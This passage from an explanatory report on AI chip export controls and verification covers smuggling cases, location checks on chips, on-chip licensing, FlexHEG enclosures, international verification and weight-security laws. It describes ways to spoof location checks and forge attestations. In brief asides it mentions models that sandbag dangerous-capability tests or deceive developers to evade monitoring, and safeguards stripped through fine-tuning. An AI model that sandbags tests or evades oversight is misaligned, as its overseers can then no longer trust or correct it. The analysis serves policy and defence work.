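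Later cases suggest the trade involves many separate groups. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 Nvidia B300 servers and described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports the arrest of a Californian computer dealer accused of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

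A gap in trade records points to smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to establish the facts once chips have left the United States. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company counted every chip. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating.

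### Finding a chip by timing its reply

Delay-based location verification checks where a chip is by timing a message to it and back. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. The server then checks the signature and measures the delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes this method and reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100.

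Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond (ms) in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. In general,

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in southern Malaysia and the server timing its replies is in Singapore. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is roughly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there through fibre would take at least about 20 ms. A reply within 10 ms would therefore show that the chip is not in China.

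Real networks are slower than this. Cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Every delay makes the chip look further away than it is, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little about its location. A chip in Malaysia on a congested network might take 30 ms to reply, and the server could not distinguish it from a chip in China.

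Timing errors matter most near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server in Hanoi would need to receive a chip's reply within about 1.5 ms to confirm that the chip was still in Vietnam. Ordinary network delays could use up most of that time. Officials could combine measurements from servers in several places, or send an inspector when the timing is inconclusive.

A smuggler might leave a computer in Malaysia to answer messages meant for a chip in China. Without the chip's key, that computer would have to forward each message to China and wait for the signature, which would take longer than a reply from a chip in Malaysia.

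The smuggler could use a faster connection to reply from farther away. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per ms, so a 10 ms reply over a direct radio link could come from 1,500 km away. A cautious regulator would use this larger distance, which still excludes China in the Malaysian example.

A stolen key would defeat the method, because a computer next to the landmark server could use it to sign immediately and make the chip appear to be wherever the smuggler wanted. Researchers attacking attestation have already extracted comparable keys from Intel processors, so the method is only as reliable as the protection of the key inside each chip.

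IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that the method would be much less precise than satellite positioning, but harder to fake and precise enough for export control. It considers a software-only version feasible in the near future. IAPS estimates that such a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of one smuggled B300 server in China.

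### When a chip does not reply

A chip cannot respond to a timing check if it is broken, in a warehouse, on a ship or on a network with no internet connection. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests using timing as a first check and following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections. According to CryptoRank, US investigators have also hidden trackers in selected shipments of AI servers. These trackers cover part of the journey before anyone switches the chips on.

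Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. If 37 per cent of a company's chips are missing, the size of the apparent gap at Megaspeed, an inspector who asks to see ten chips chosen at random by serial number has a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only 1 per cent are missing, the inspector has to check about 300 for a 95 per cent chance.

An inspection works only if the chip shown is the one on the list. Dummy servers with convincing labels could fool an inspector who only reads serial numbers. An inspector who asked each chip to sign a random message would catch them, because they could not sign it with the missing chips' keys.

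Nvidia already sells software, called Fleet Intelligence, that collects location and other data from a customer's chips through an open-source program the customer installs. The software cannot switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it a weak defence against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Refusal would then become a warning sign, and Nvidia could stop supplying the customer. But according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how audits will confirm a location. The software covers just over 100,000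 chips so far, while Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers took 466,000 to China in 2024 and 2025.

### Rules about how someone uses a chip

A chip's location does not reveal who is using it, since a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing anything. Other mechanisms would therefore measure or restrict the work a chip does.

**Usage reports** would record how much computation a chip has performed, so an inspector could compare the total with what its owner declared. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already counts its calculations, memory use and traffic with other chips. These counters are the cheapest starting point but also the weakest against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia built them to find faults and software can access them through the firmware.

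A stronger design by the researcher James Petrie would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to disable some essential circuitry. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one, though none would have a protective case.

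**Limits on linking chips** would make it harder to build a large training cluster from chips sold for small jobs. If chips training a model had to exchange 100 gigabytes after every step, each exchange would take a quarter of a second at 400 gigabytes per second but 100 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second, leaving the chips idle most of the time. Each chip could still run smaller models on its own.

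Developers are looking for training methods that need less communication between chips, and Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to compute governance. A limit on linking chips would also do little to stop someone from running stolen weights. If a few dozen chips can run a frontier model, any limit loose enough for ordinary business use would probably allow that many.

**Licences that expire** would enforce a rule even if nobody knew where the chip was. In Petrie's design, the chip generates a random number, and an authority signs a licence containing that number and an allowance of computation. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits, then reduces the allowance as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

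A smuggled chip would soon become useless unless its new owner could obtain or forge licences. A legitimate customer's chip would also become useless if the licensing authority had a technical failure, went out of business or fell out with the customer's government.

### How close are these mechanisms?

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four classes of feasibility. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. Monitoring is rated much less feasible when the owner might cheat.

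| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable | Miss chips that companies own and use themselves |
| Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic | Currently deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion | Untested against users who disguise their work |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split work between providers |
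| Monitoring a site's electricity use | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Other large computing jobs look similar |
| Counting computation on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, for example, but on machines whose users were not trying to hide it.

Ansari finds that hardware that enforces rules is also among the least mature mechanisms. The taxonomy cites one estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Counted from 2026, widespread use would come between late 2031 and 2034. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, not test results, though Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

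### The owner as the attacker

The owner of a chip that enforces an export rule, unlike most computer owners, may want its protection to fail, and has the chip's whole working life to attack it. They can refuse updates, cut the power at a chosen moment, open the chip under a microscope and practise attacks on spare chips.

The cheap hardware attacks on confidential computing succeeded against processors whose makers had decided not to defend against people with physical access, but chips that enforce export rules need that defence.

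Imperfect protection can still discourage a smuggler who works for profit. A B300 server sells in China for roughly twice its American price, which leaves a margin of about $69,000 for each of its eight chips before other expenses. Tampering that cost $5,000 per chip would hardly affect that margin, but if tampering destroyed half of the chips, the smuggler would only break even. Prices in China might rise in response, which would restore some of the profit. A state that wanted the chips for its own laboratories would not care about profit.

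Ansari argues that governments should aim for chips that reveal tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because absolute protection is unrealistic. This suits declared data centres, where inspectors can return to check the seals. It is much less useful for smuggled chips, which inspectors will never see. Tampering with those chips has to be detectable remotely, for instance because a damaged chip can no longer sign its replies, or else it has to make the chip stop working.

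### A guard inside the same case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British government research funding agency ARIA, proposes the most ambitious design, FlexHEG. It would add a second processor that can enforce different rules as policy changes, instead of building one rule into a chip.

This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all data going in or out. It could verify the chip's approximate location, limit the total computation used to train a model, require a valid licence for large jobs, or let an encrypted model run only on approved devices. It could also confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing how large the run was. Depending on the agreement, the chip's owner, a government or a group of states could set the rules.

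The AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor share a sealed, tamper-proof enclosure. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, a separate circuit erases the chips' secrets, including the private key used to sign their statements. The owner could then no longer use the chip to prove anything to an inspector or to receive encrypted models. Optionally, the circuit also blows many microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

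Erasing the key is enough to prevent a false report, but only the fuses stop an owner from using the chip. The sensors would also have to work while the chip is unplugged, because an owner can cut the power before opening the case.

A chip could be designed to stop working unless it installs a firmware update every three months. This would prevent a hostile owner from keeping an old version with a known flaw, which is otherwise one of the owner's main advantages. It would not help against flaws in the circuits themselves.

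Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand attacks by even highly motivated states. They are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks but creates a single point of failure. He also notes that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. FlexHEG is therefore still at the research stage, and an export rule written today cannot rely on it.

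### The dispute over backdoors

Nvidia argues that building controls into chips would make them less secure. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A kill switch lets somebody disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way around its protections. Nvidia argued that no secret backdoor is good, and that either feature would give hackers a way in.

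China, as a buyer of chips, raised the same fear. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did.

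Supporters of location checks reply that reporting a chip's location is different from controlling the chip. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the American bill on chip tracking, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and mechanisms that disable chips outside a set area. But the clause quoted in its campaign document, *The Chip Security Act*, only prevents the bill from being read as requiring these features and does not ban them.

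In response to criticism about secrecy, the FlexHEG designers propose publishing the whole design for anyone to audit. They also keep the circuit that destroys secrets separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A foreign buyer would still need a way to check that the factory had built the published design and added nothing.

These replies are stronger for location checks than for licences. Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence can locate chips using open-source software that cannot disable them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips to guard against theft. Nvidia's strongest objection is to kill switches, so it does not apply to tools that only track location.

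Whoever signs a chip's expiring licences or compulsory updates can disable it by refusing to sign, even if the design is public and has no shut-off command. A thief who stole the signing key could keep smuggled chips running. A hacker who disrupted the signing service for long enough could stop every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals or power companies. Requiring signatures from several parties would make the key harder to steal, but it could also give each party a veto.

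Foreign governments have reason to worry about both the tracking bill and what may follow it. Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, plans to introduce a stricter proposal in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online.

### The Chip Security Act and related bills

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would make exporters secure advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" and report credible evidence of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

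According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately given him a different answer: "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The account is more believable because Nvidia decided two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence.

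The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. By 4 December, the leaders of both chambers and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that they also agreed to include two other chip measures. None of the three was law yet, and the White House could still press for changes.

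| Bill | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track or keep an inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Match Act | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China | Cleared for the defence bill |
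| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips abroad | Proposed |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected | Passed by the Senate |

The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the bill on renting chips, and *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* sets out the rewards for whistleblowers.

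The Chip Security Act may require much less technology than the dispute over it suggests. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, accepts some existing business practices as security mechanisms, and lets the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules. The Commerce Department would choose among options including signal-based checks and periodic on-site audits.

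Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. The Supermicro case supports this objection, since prosecutors say the defendants staged a display for inspectors. Compliance would be much harder to fake if audits came at random times and each chip had to sign a fresh message.

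The committee's text gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If Congress passes the defence bill in December 2026, the rule could come as late as December 2027. It would cover chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad, but would not help locate or disable the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already taken to China.

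## Would an international agreement on AI depend on security?

Export rules can limit how many chips a rival gets, but they do not reveal how it uses the chips it has. Governments that wanted to limit each other's AI development would need an agreement and a way to check that everyone kept it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could verify such an agreement. Thiergart is also the first author of the draft SL5 standard.

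Scher and Thiergart assume that both governments want an agreement but do not trust each other. A state that cheats would have the abilities of an OC5 attacker and physical access to the chips, and it might spend billions of dollars on the deception. Scher and Thiergart concede that an agreement might be unnecessary for a while if export controls and very strong protection of weights kept frontier AI inside the United States, where domestic law could govern it. Neither condition holds today, given the scale of chip smuggling and the reported security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic.

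### Why inspectors need to know about every copy

An agreement might ban the use of a model to design weapons, or require a safety filter to run alongside it. To verify compliance, inspectors would have to know about every running copy of the model and confirm that each has the required oversight. Someone could break the rule by secretly running one copy on a few dozen chips, however closely inspectors watched the others.

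The solution Scher and Thiergart find most promising is to keep a model's weights in the data centre where it was trained, and perhaps a few others, and to monitor those sites closely. Nobody can count the copies of a model after its weights have leaked, and Scher and Thiergart warn that strong protection of weights may be the only chance to monitor inference at all.

Security normally protects model weights from outsiders, but under an international agreement the developer or its government might be the one to take them. A government could, for example, order the developer's staff to copy the weights to a secret military site. Other countries would therefore need evidence that the defences hold against both the developer and its government. The draft SL5 standard was not written for this purpose, since it lets a company's own security chief certify the building. Scher and Thiergart suggest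 that countries could work on the security together, and estimate that this way of containing weights would take one to five years to develop.

They also consider ways to track copies without confining them. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only listed chips can decrypt them, but the chips would have to withstand tampering by a state that owns them. Or a monitored data centre could run one essential part of the model, such as a single layer, while the rest ran anywhere. That would fail if somebody rebuilt that part. Building restrictions into nearly all the world's AI chips would take two to six years, and probably wouldn't help with a model that runs on consumer hardware.

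A later assessment, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), is no more encouraging. It rates twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, although fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production. The ratings are mostly one researcher's. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness and gave the same rating for five.

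### Verification methods and how long they would take

The methods that are ready soonest require the most access. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors inside a data centre can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

| Method | What it could show | What inspectors need | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Where declared chips are | Entry to data centres | Under 1 year |
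| Whistleblower protection and interviews | Many kinds of violation | Contact with staff | Under 1 year |
| Power-use signatures | Whether chips are doing an approved job | Temporary access to code | Under 2 years |
| Security processor added beside existing chips | What a chip is doing, or where it is | Temporary access to chips | 1 to 3 years |
| Matching a tested model to the deployed one | That nobody swapped the model | A protected environment both sides trust | 1 to 4 years |
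| Weights confined to a few sites | Where every copy runs | Continuous monitoring of security | 1 to 5 years |

These are rough estimates from November 2024.

A data centre's operator could try to show that nobody is secretly training a large model there by accounting for its chip-hours. The operator records what the chips did, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator argues that too few unexplained hours remain for a violation. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can explain 95 per cent of them. The remaining 3.6 million hours a month would take almost six years to add up to the training run for Grok 4. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, an equally capable model would need only about 9 million hours three years later, and that many unexplained hours would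 accumulate in two and a half months. Inspectors would have to become more thorough every year to keep the same assurance.

Limits on linking chips could also support an agreement. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links between them but an outside connection only fast enough for text answers. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code.

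With a limit of 32 megabits per second, a thief would need 5.8 days to copy 2 terabytes of weights, and an uncompressed training update of the same size would take just as long to send. Compression would help someone cheating on the agreement more than it would help a thief, though. If a new training method made updates a thousand times smaller, each exchange would take about eight minutes. The limit would also interfere with permitted work on images and video.

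### Inspection and secrecy

The draft SL5 standard protects weights by keeping almost everyone away from them, but an agreement might require the developer to admit officials from the country most likely to steal them. Scher and Thiergart write that in some futures a developer's code and weights could be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. Inspectors who saw the code might have to live on site for a time, with restricted communication with their home country. Scher and Thiergart expect that rapid progress could make what the inspectors learned obsolete within months or a couple of years. That would limit the harm from a leak, but a good algorithmic idea is easy to remember and could be valuable immediately.

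A government can weaken its security by proving to a rival that the security is good. If it shows exactly how it stops model weights from leaving a building, the rival's spies learn what they have to defeat. Anthropic redacted its caveats about its own controls for a similar reason.

Several proposals try to give inspectors an answer without the secrets behind it, which cryptographers call a zero-knowledge approach.

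The operator records each job in enough detail for someone to repeat it. A data centre that both countries trust re-runs a sample of the work and reports only whether the results match. It could also confirm a specific fact, such as the design of the model.

An inspector reviews the code once while instruments record the chips' power use as a signature. After that, inspectors monitor only the power use and ask to see the code again if the pattern changes. Without this baseline, a state might easily cheat. If training typically used 40 per cent of a chip's capacity and inference 20 per cent, the state could disguise training as inference by running it at half speed. Signatures should also protect users' data, because a model probably produces much the same pattern whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity.

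Confidential computing could let an inspector test a developer's model without either seeing the other's secrets. The developer would load the model and the inspector would load the tests. The chip's attestation would identify the weights it ran, so the inspector could check that the developer had not substituted a safer model for the one in use.

Two countries could jointly build an AI inspector that examines a model in detail and reports only a short conclusion. Both would have to trust that nobody could manipulate the inspector into giving a false report or leaking details of the model.

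All four depend on equipment that neither side has secretly altered. The trusted data centre requires confidence in every company that designed or made its chips. Open-source processors are easier to check but far slower than current AI chips. Attacks with cheap equipment have already forged attestations, which is a more immediate problem for the sealed test. Better tests are also needed, because a developer could train a model to perform badly on purpose when tested for dangerous skills.

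Ansari adds that governments can require new features in nearly all advanced chips only while so few companies make those chips. The number of chipmakers may stay that small only for about as long as it takes to develop the features.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that cannot inspect a rival's AI project might threaten to wreck it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the leading AI powers are already in this position. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

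The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state with far more powerful AI than anyone else might use it to dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals lose either way, so they have a motive to stop the project before it succeeds. They also have the means, from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres. On this reasoning, a government that expects sabotage has little to gain from racing for dominance and should hold back.

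Strong data-centre security would remove the milder forms of sabotage. A site at SL5 should keep out nearly all spies and hackers, but its shielded rooms and isolated network would not stop a missile. A worried rival would know less about the project and might have to choose between accepting it and committing an act of war. Tight security could therefore make a rival's threat of sabotage less believable, or make the sabotage more destructive if the rival carried it out.

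SL3 would fit the theory better, because it stops criminals but leaves states able to spy and interfere. States could also steal the weights. A rival that can steal a model has less reason to destroy the project, but more parties would then have the model, and nobody could count the copies.

The move to higher security could be dangerous. The SL5 draft is meant to let a developer switch to SL5 within six months. A rival that noticed the switch might take it for the start of a dash and attack while it still could.

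MAIM may also fail even where data centres are easy to attack, because a rival may not recognise a dangerous project in time, especially if the decisive advance is an idea rather than a new building. Defenders of MAIM can answer that putting an idea into practice still takes large numbers of chips and people, and that spies can watch both. This is a reasonable answer today, but better algorithms and distributed training will weaken it.

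A model can survive the destruction of a data centre, because the developer can keep copies of the weights elsewhere and move the work to other chips. Sabotage can therefore delay the developer at most. A delay might be enough if the two governments use it to negotiate. Otherwise, the attacker has to strike again, and the target is now better defended.

The hardest problem is deciding when to act. AI improves gradually, and a government that has tolerated each small step will struggle to explain why the next one justifies an attack on a nuclear power. The two sides could agree on a limit in advance, such as AI research that runs without people, but they would again need a way to verify that neither had crossed it.

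Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres show that a state can put a data centre out of action for months. But they are weak evidence for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because they took place in a regional war, hit general cloud facilities in countries without nuclear weapons, and were not an attempt to stop an AI project.

### Proposals for an international agency

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would monitor whether countries' national rules on frontier training met agreed standards, and would help countries share the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests of models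 and only later trying out inspections of data centres.

Belfield proposes enforcing this through a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. Belfield argues that chips suit this approach even better than nuclear technology. Each of the nuclear industry's controlled goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

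The incentive works only on countries that need to import chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also thinks China is many years behind. If he is right on both points, the threat of losing imports still has some force, but China, the country that matters most to an agreement, is trying to end its dependence on them.

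Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together at a few heavily protected sites. Fewer sites would be easier to guard and inspect. But China might see the project as the kind of bid for dominance that rivals are expected to sabotage under MAIM, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the plan's last phase. The whole plan could take decades, and Belfield accepts that it would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training made huge data centres unnecessary.

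Gomes wants an international body for nearly the opposite purpose. It would have a role similar to the IAEA's, but would aim to make openly available models safer, using chips that attest to what they are running. Countries could keep downloading weights, and the checks would happen where people use them.

### Would containing weights concentrate power?

An agreement that confines weights to a few monitored sites rules out publishing them. Gomes argues that such restrictions make most countries more dependent on a few states and companies. He cites research that found public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that anyone can rent) in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 regions with these chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Downloading published weights may be the only way for a country that cannot train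 its own models to run one without a foreign provider's permission.

Scher and Thiergart favour concentrating chips in a few places because fewer governments would then have to take part in an agreement. They argue that many people could still use the chips, as they already do through cloud computing. But remote access does not give customers abroad control, because they still send their data to a foreign company, and that company's government can cut them off.

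Gomes also doubts that restricting access to weights makes models much safer, because users can remove a model's safeguards without that access. In one experiment he cites, researchers did this to an OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples at a cost of less than 20 cents. The experiment shows that closed models need better protection, but their misuse is still easier to stop, because a company can withdraw the fine-tuning service or ban the customer, whereas nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

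An agreement could reduce the burden on other countries by confining only the few models that pose the gravest risks. It would also need to guarantee access to those models, but a country that fears depending on the governments that hold the weights may not trust their guarantee. President Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Such a policy would reduce the number of countries inspectors need to visit and worsen the imbalance Gomes describes.

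### What the United States and China have discussed

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. They also agreed to hold talks that Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to the Greek site InfoCom, the White House announcement did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would trigger a message or what information the message would contain.

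In November, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). This could eventually help inspectors agree on tests, but it wouldn't give either country a way to check the other's models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says more generally that AI should remain under human control. Neither account describes a way to verify the commitment. Rules about how people use a model are the hardest kind to check, and the relevant copies would be in military systems that neither country is likely to open to inspectors.

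No reported commitment covers counting chips, visiting data centres or protecting weights. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent abroad. The news agency Interfax-Ukraine reports that Trump told the summit he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

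Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful warning about an AI agent that has broken into foreign systems would have to describe what the agent can do and which weakness it exploited, and a rival could use both.

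## What do laws and official standards require?

Binding duties to protect model weights come from the European Union, American states and the US Congress. Talks between the US and China have produced no reported commitment to protect them. None of the binding duties appears to require developers to meet a specified level of security. The EU requires "adequate" protection, and California requires large developers to publish a description of theirs. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. US defence legislation sets a higher goal, but only for AI that the military acquires.

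### Europe's "adequate" protection

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). Models with systemic risk are those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

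Article 55 does not define "adequate". Recital 115, which helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duties, lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, according to the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. The European Commission's *Recital 115* adds that protection should cover the model's entire life cycle where appropriate. But the Act applies to models on the EU market, so a developer that uses its best model only internally may not be covered.

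Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers digital security, physical security and insider risks, according to ASIS International. Each company that signs must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which roughly matches RAND's OC3, as well as any other attackers the company expects given what its models can do. The Code leaves that last judgement to the company, though a frontier developer would struggle to argue that it does not expect foreign intelligence services.

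The Code lists measures such as encrypting weights, keeping a register of every place that stores them and hiring outsiders to review security. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one the public can download, so the commitment can lapse within months if open-weight developers catch up.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A provider that does not sign must still meet the security duty in Article 55 of the AI Act and show in some other way that it complies. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion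 could be fined up to €600 million.

### One template in three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it and review it every year. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

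This wording covers theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders, but not algorithmic insights, chips or buildings. The law does not define "unreleased". It probably means weights that the developer has not published, even if customers can use the model over the internet, but a company could argue that it means only models not yet on sale.

While legislators were considering the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) wrote that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Companies may redact details to protect their trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

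SB 53 would not require developers to report most thefts of weights to the state. It counts a theft as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and an intelligence service that quietly used a stolen model might cause neither. A developer would have to report a theft that led to a catastrophe, but too late to prevent it. OpenAI would not have had to report its 2023 breach, in which the hacker reached no weights and injured nobody.

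The law treats deceptive models more strictly. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade its controls if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. The developer might therefore have to report a model that deceived it to get around its monitoring, but not a spy who copied the same model's weights. It must report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

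SB 53 requires no audit, so the state depends partly on employees to reveal violations. The law protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General or a federal authority. For this purpose, the risks include thefts of weights that cause only a loss of property, so the law probably protects the engineers who guard the weights. These employees can sue a company that retaliates against them. However, only the Attorney General can seek the law's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for the law's main duties.

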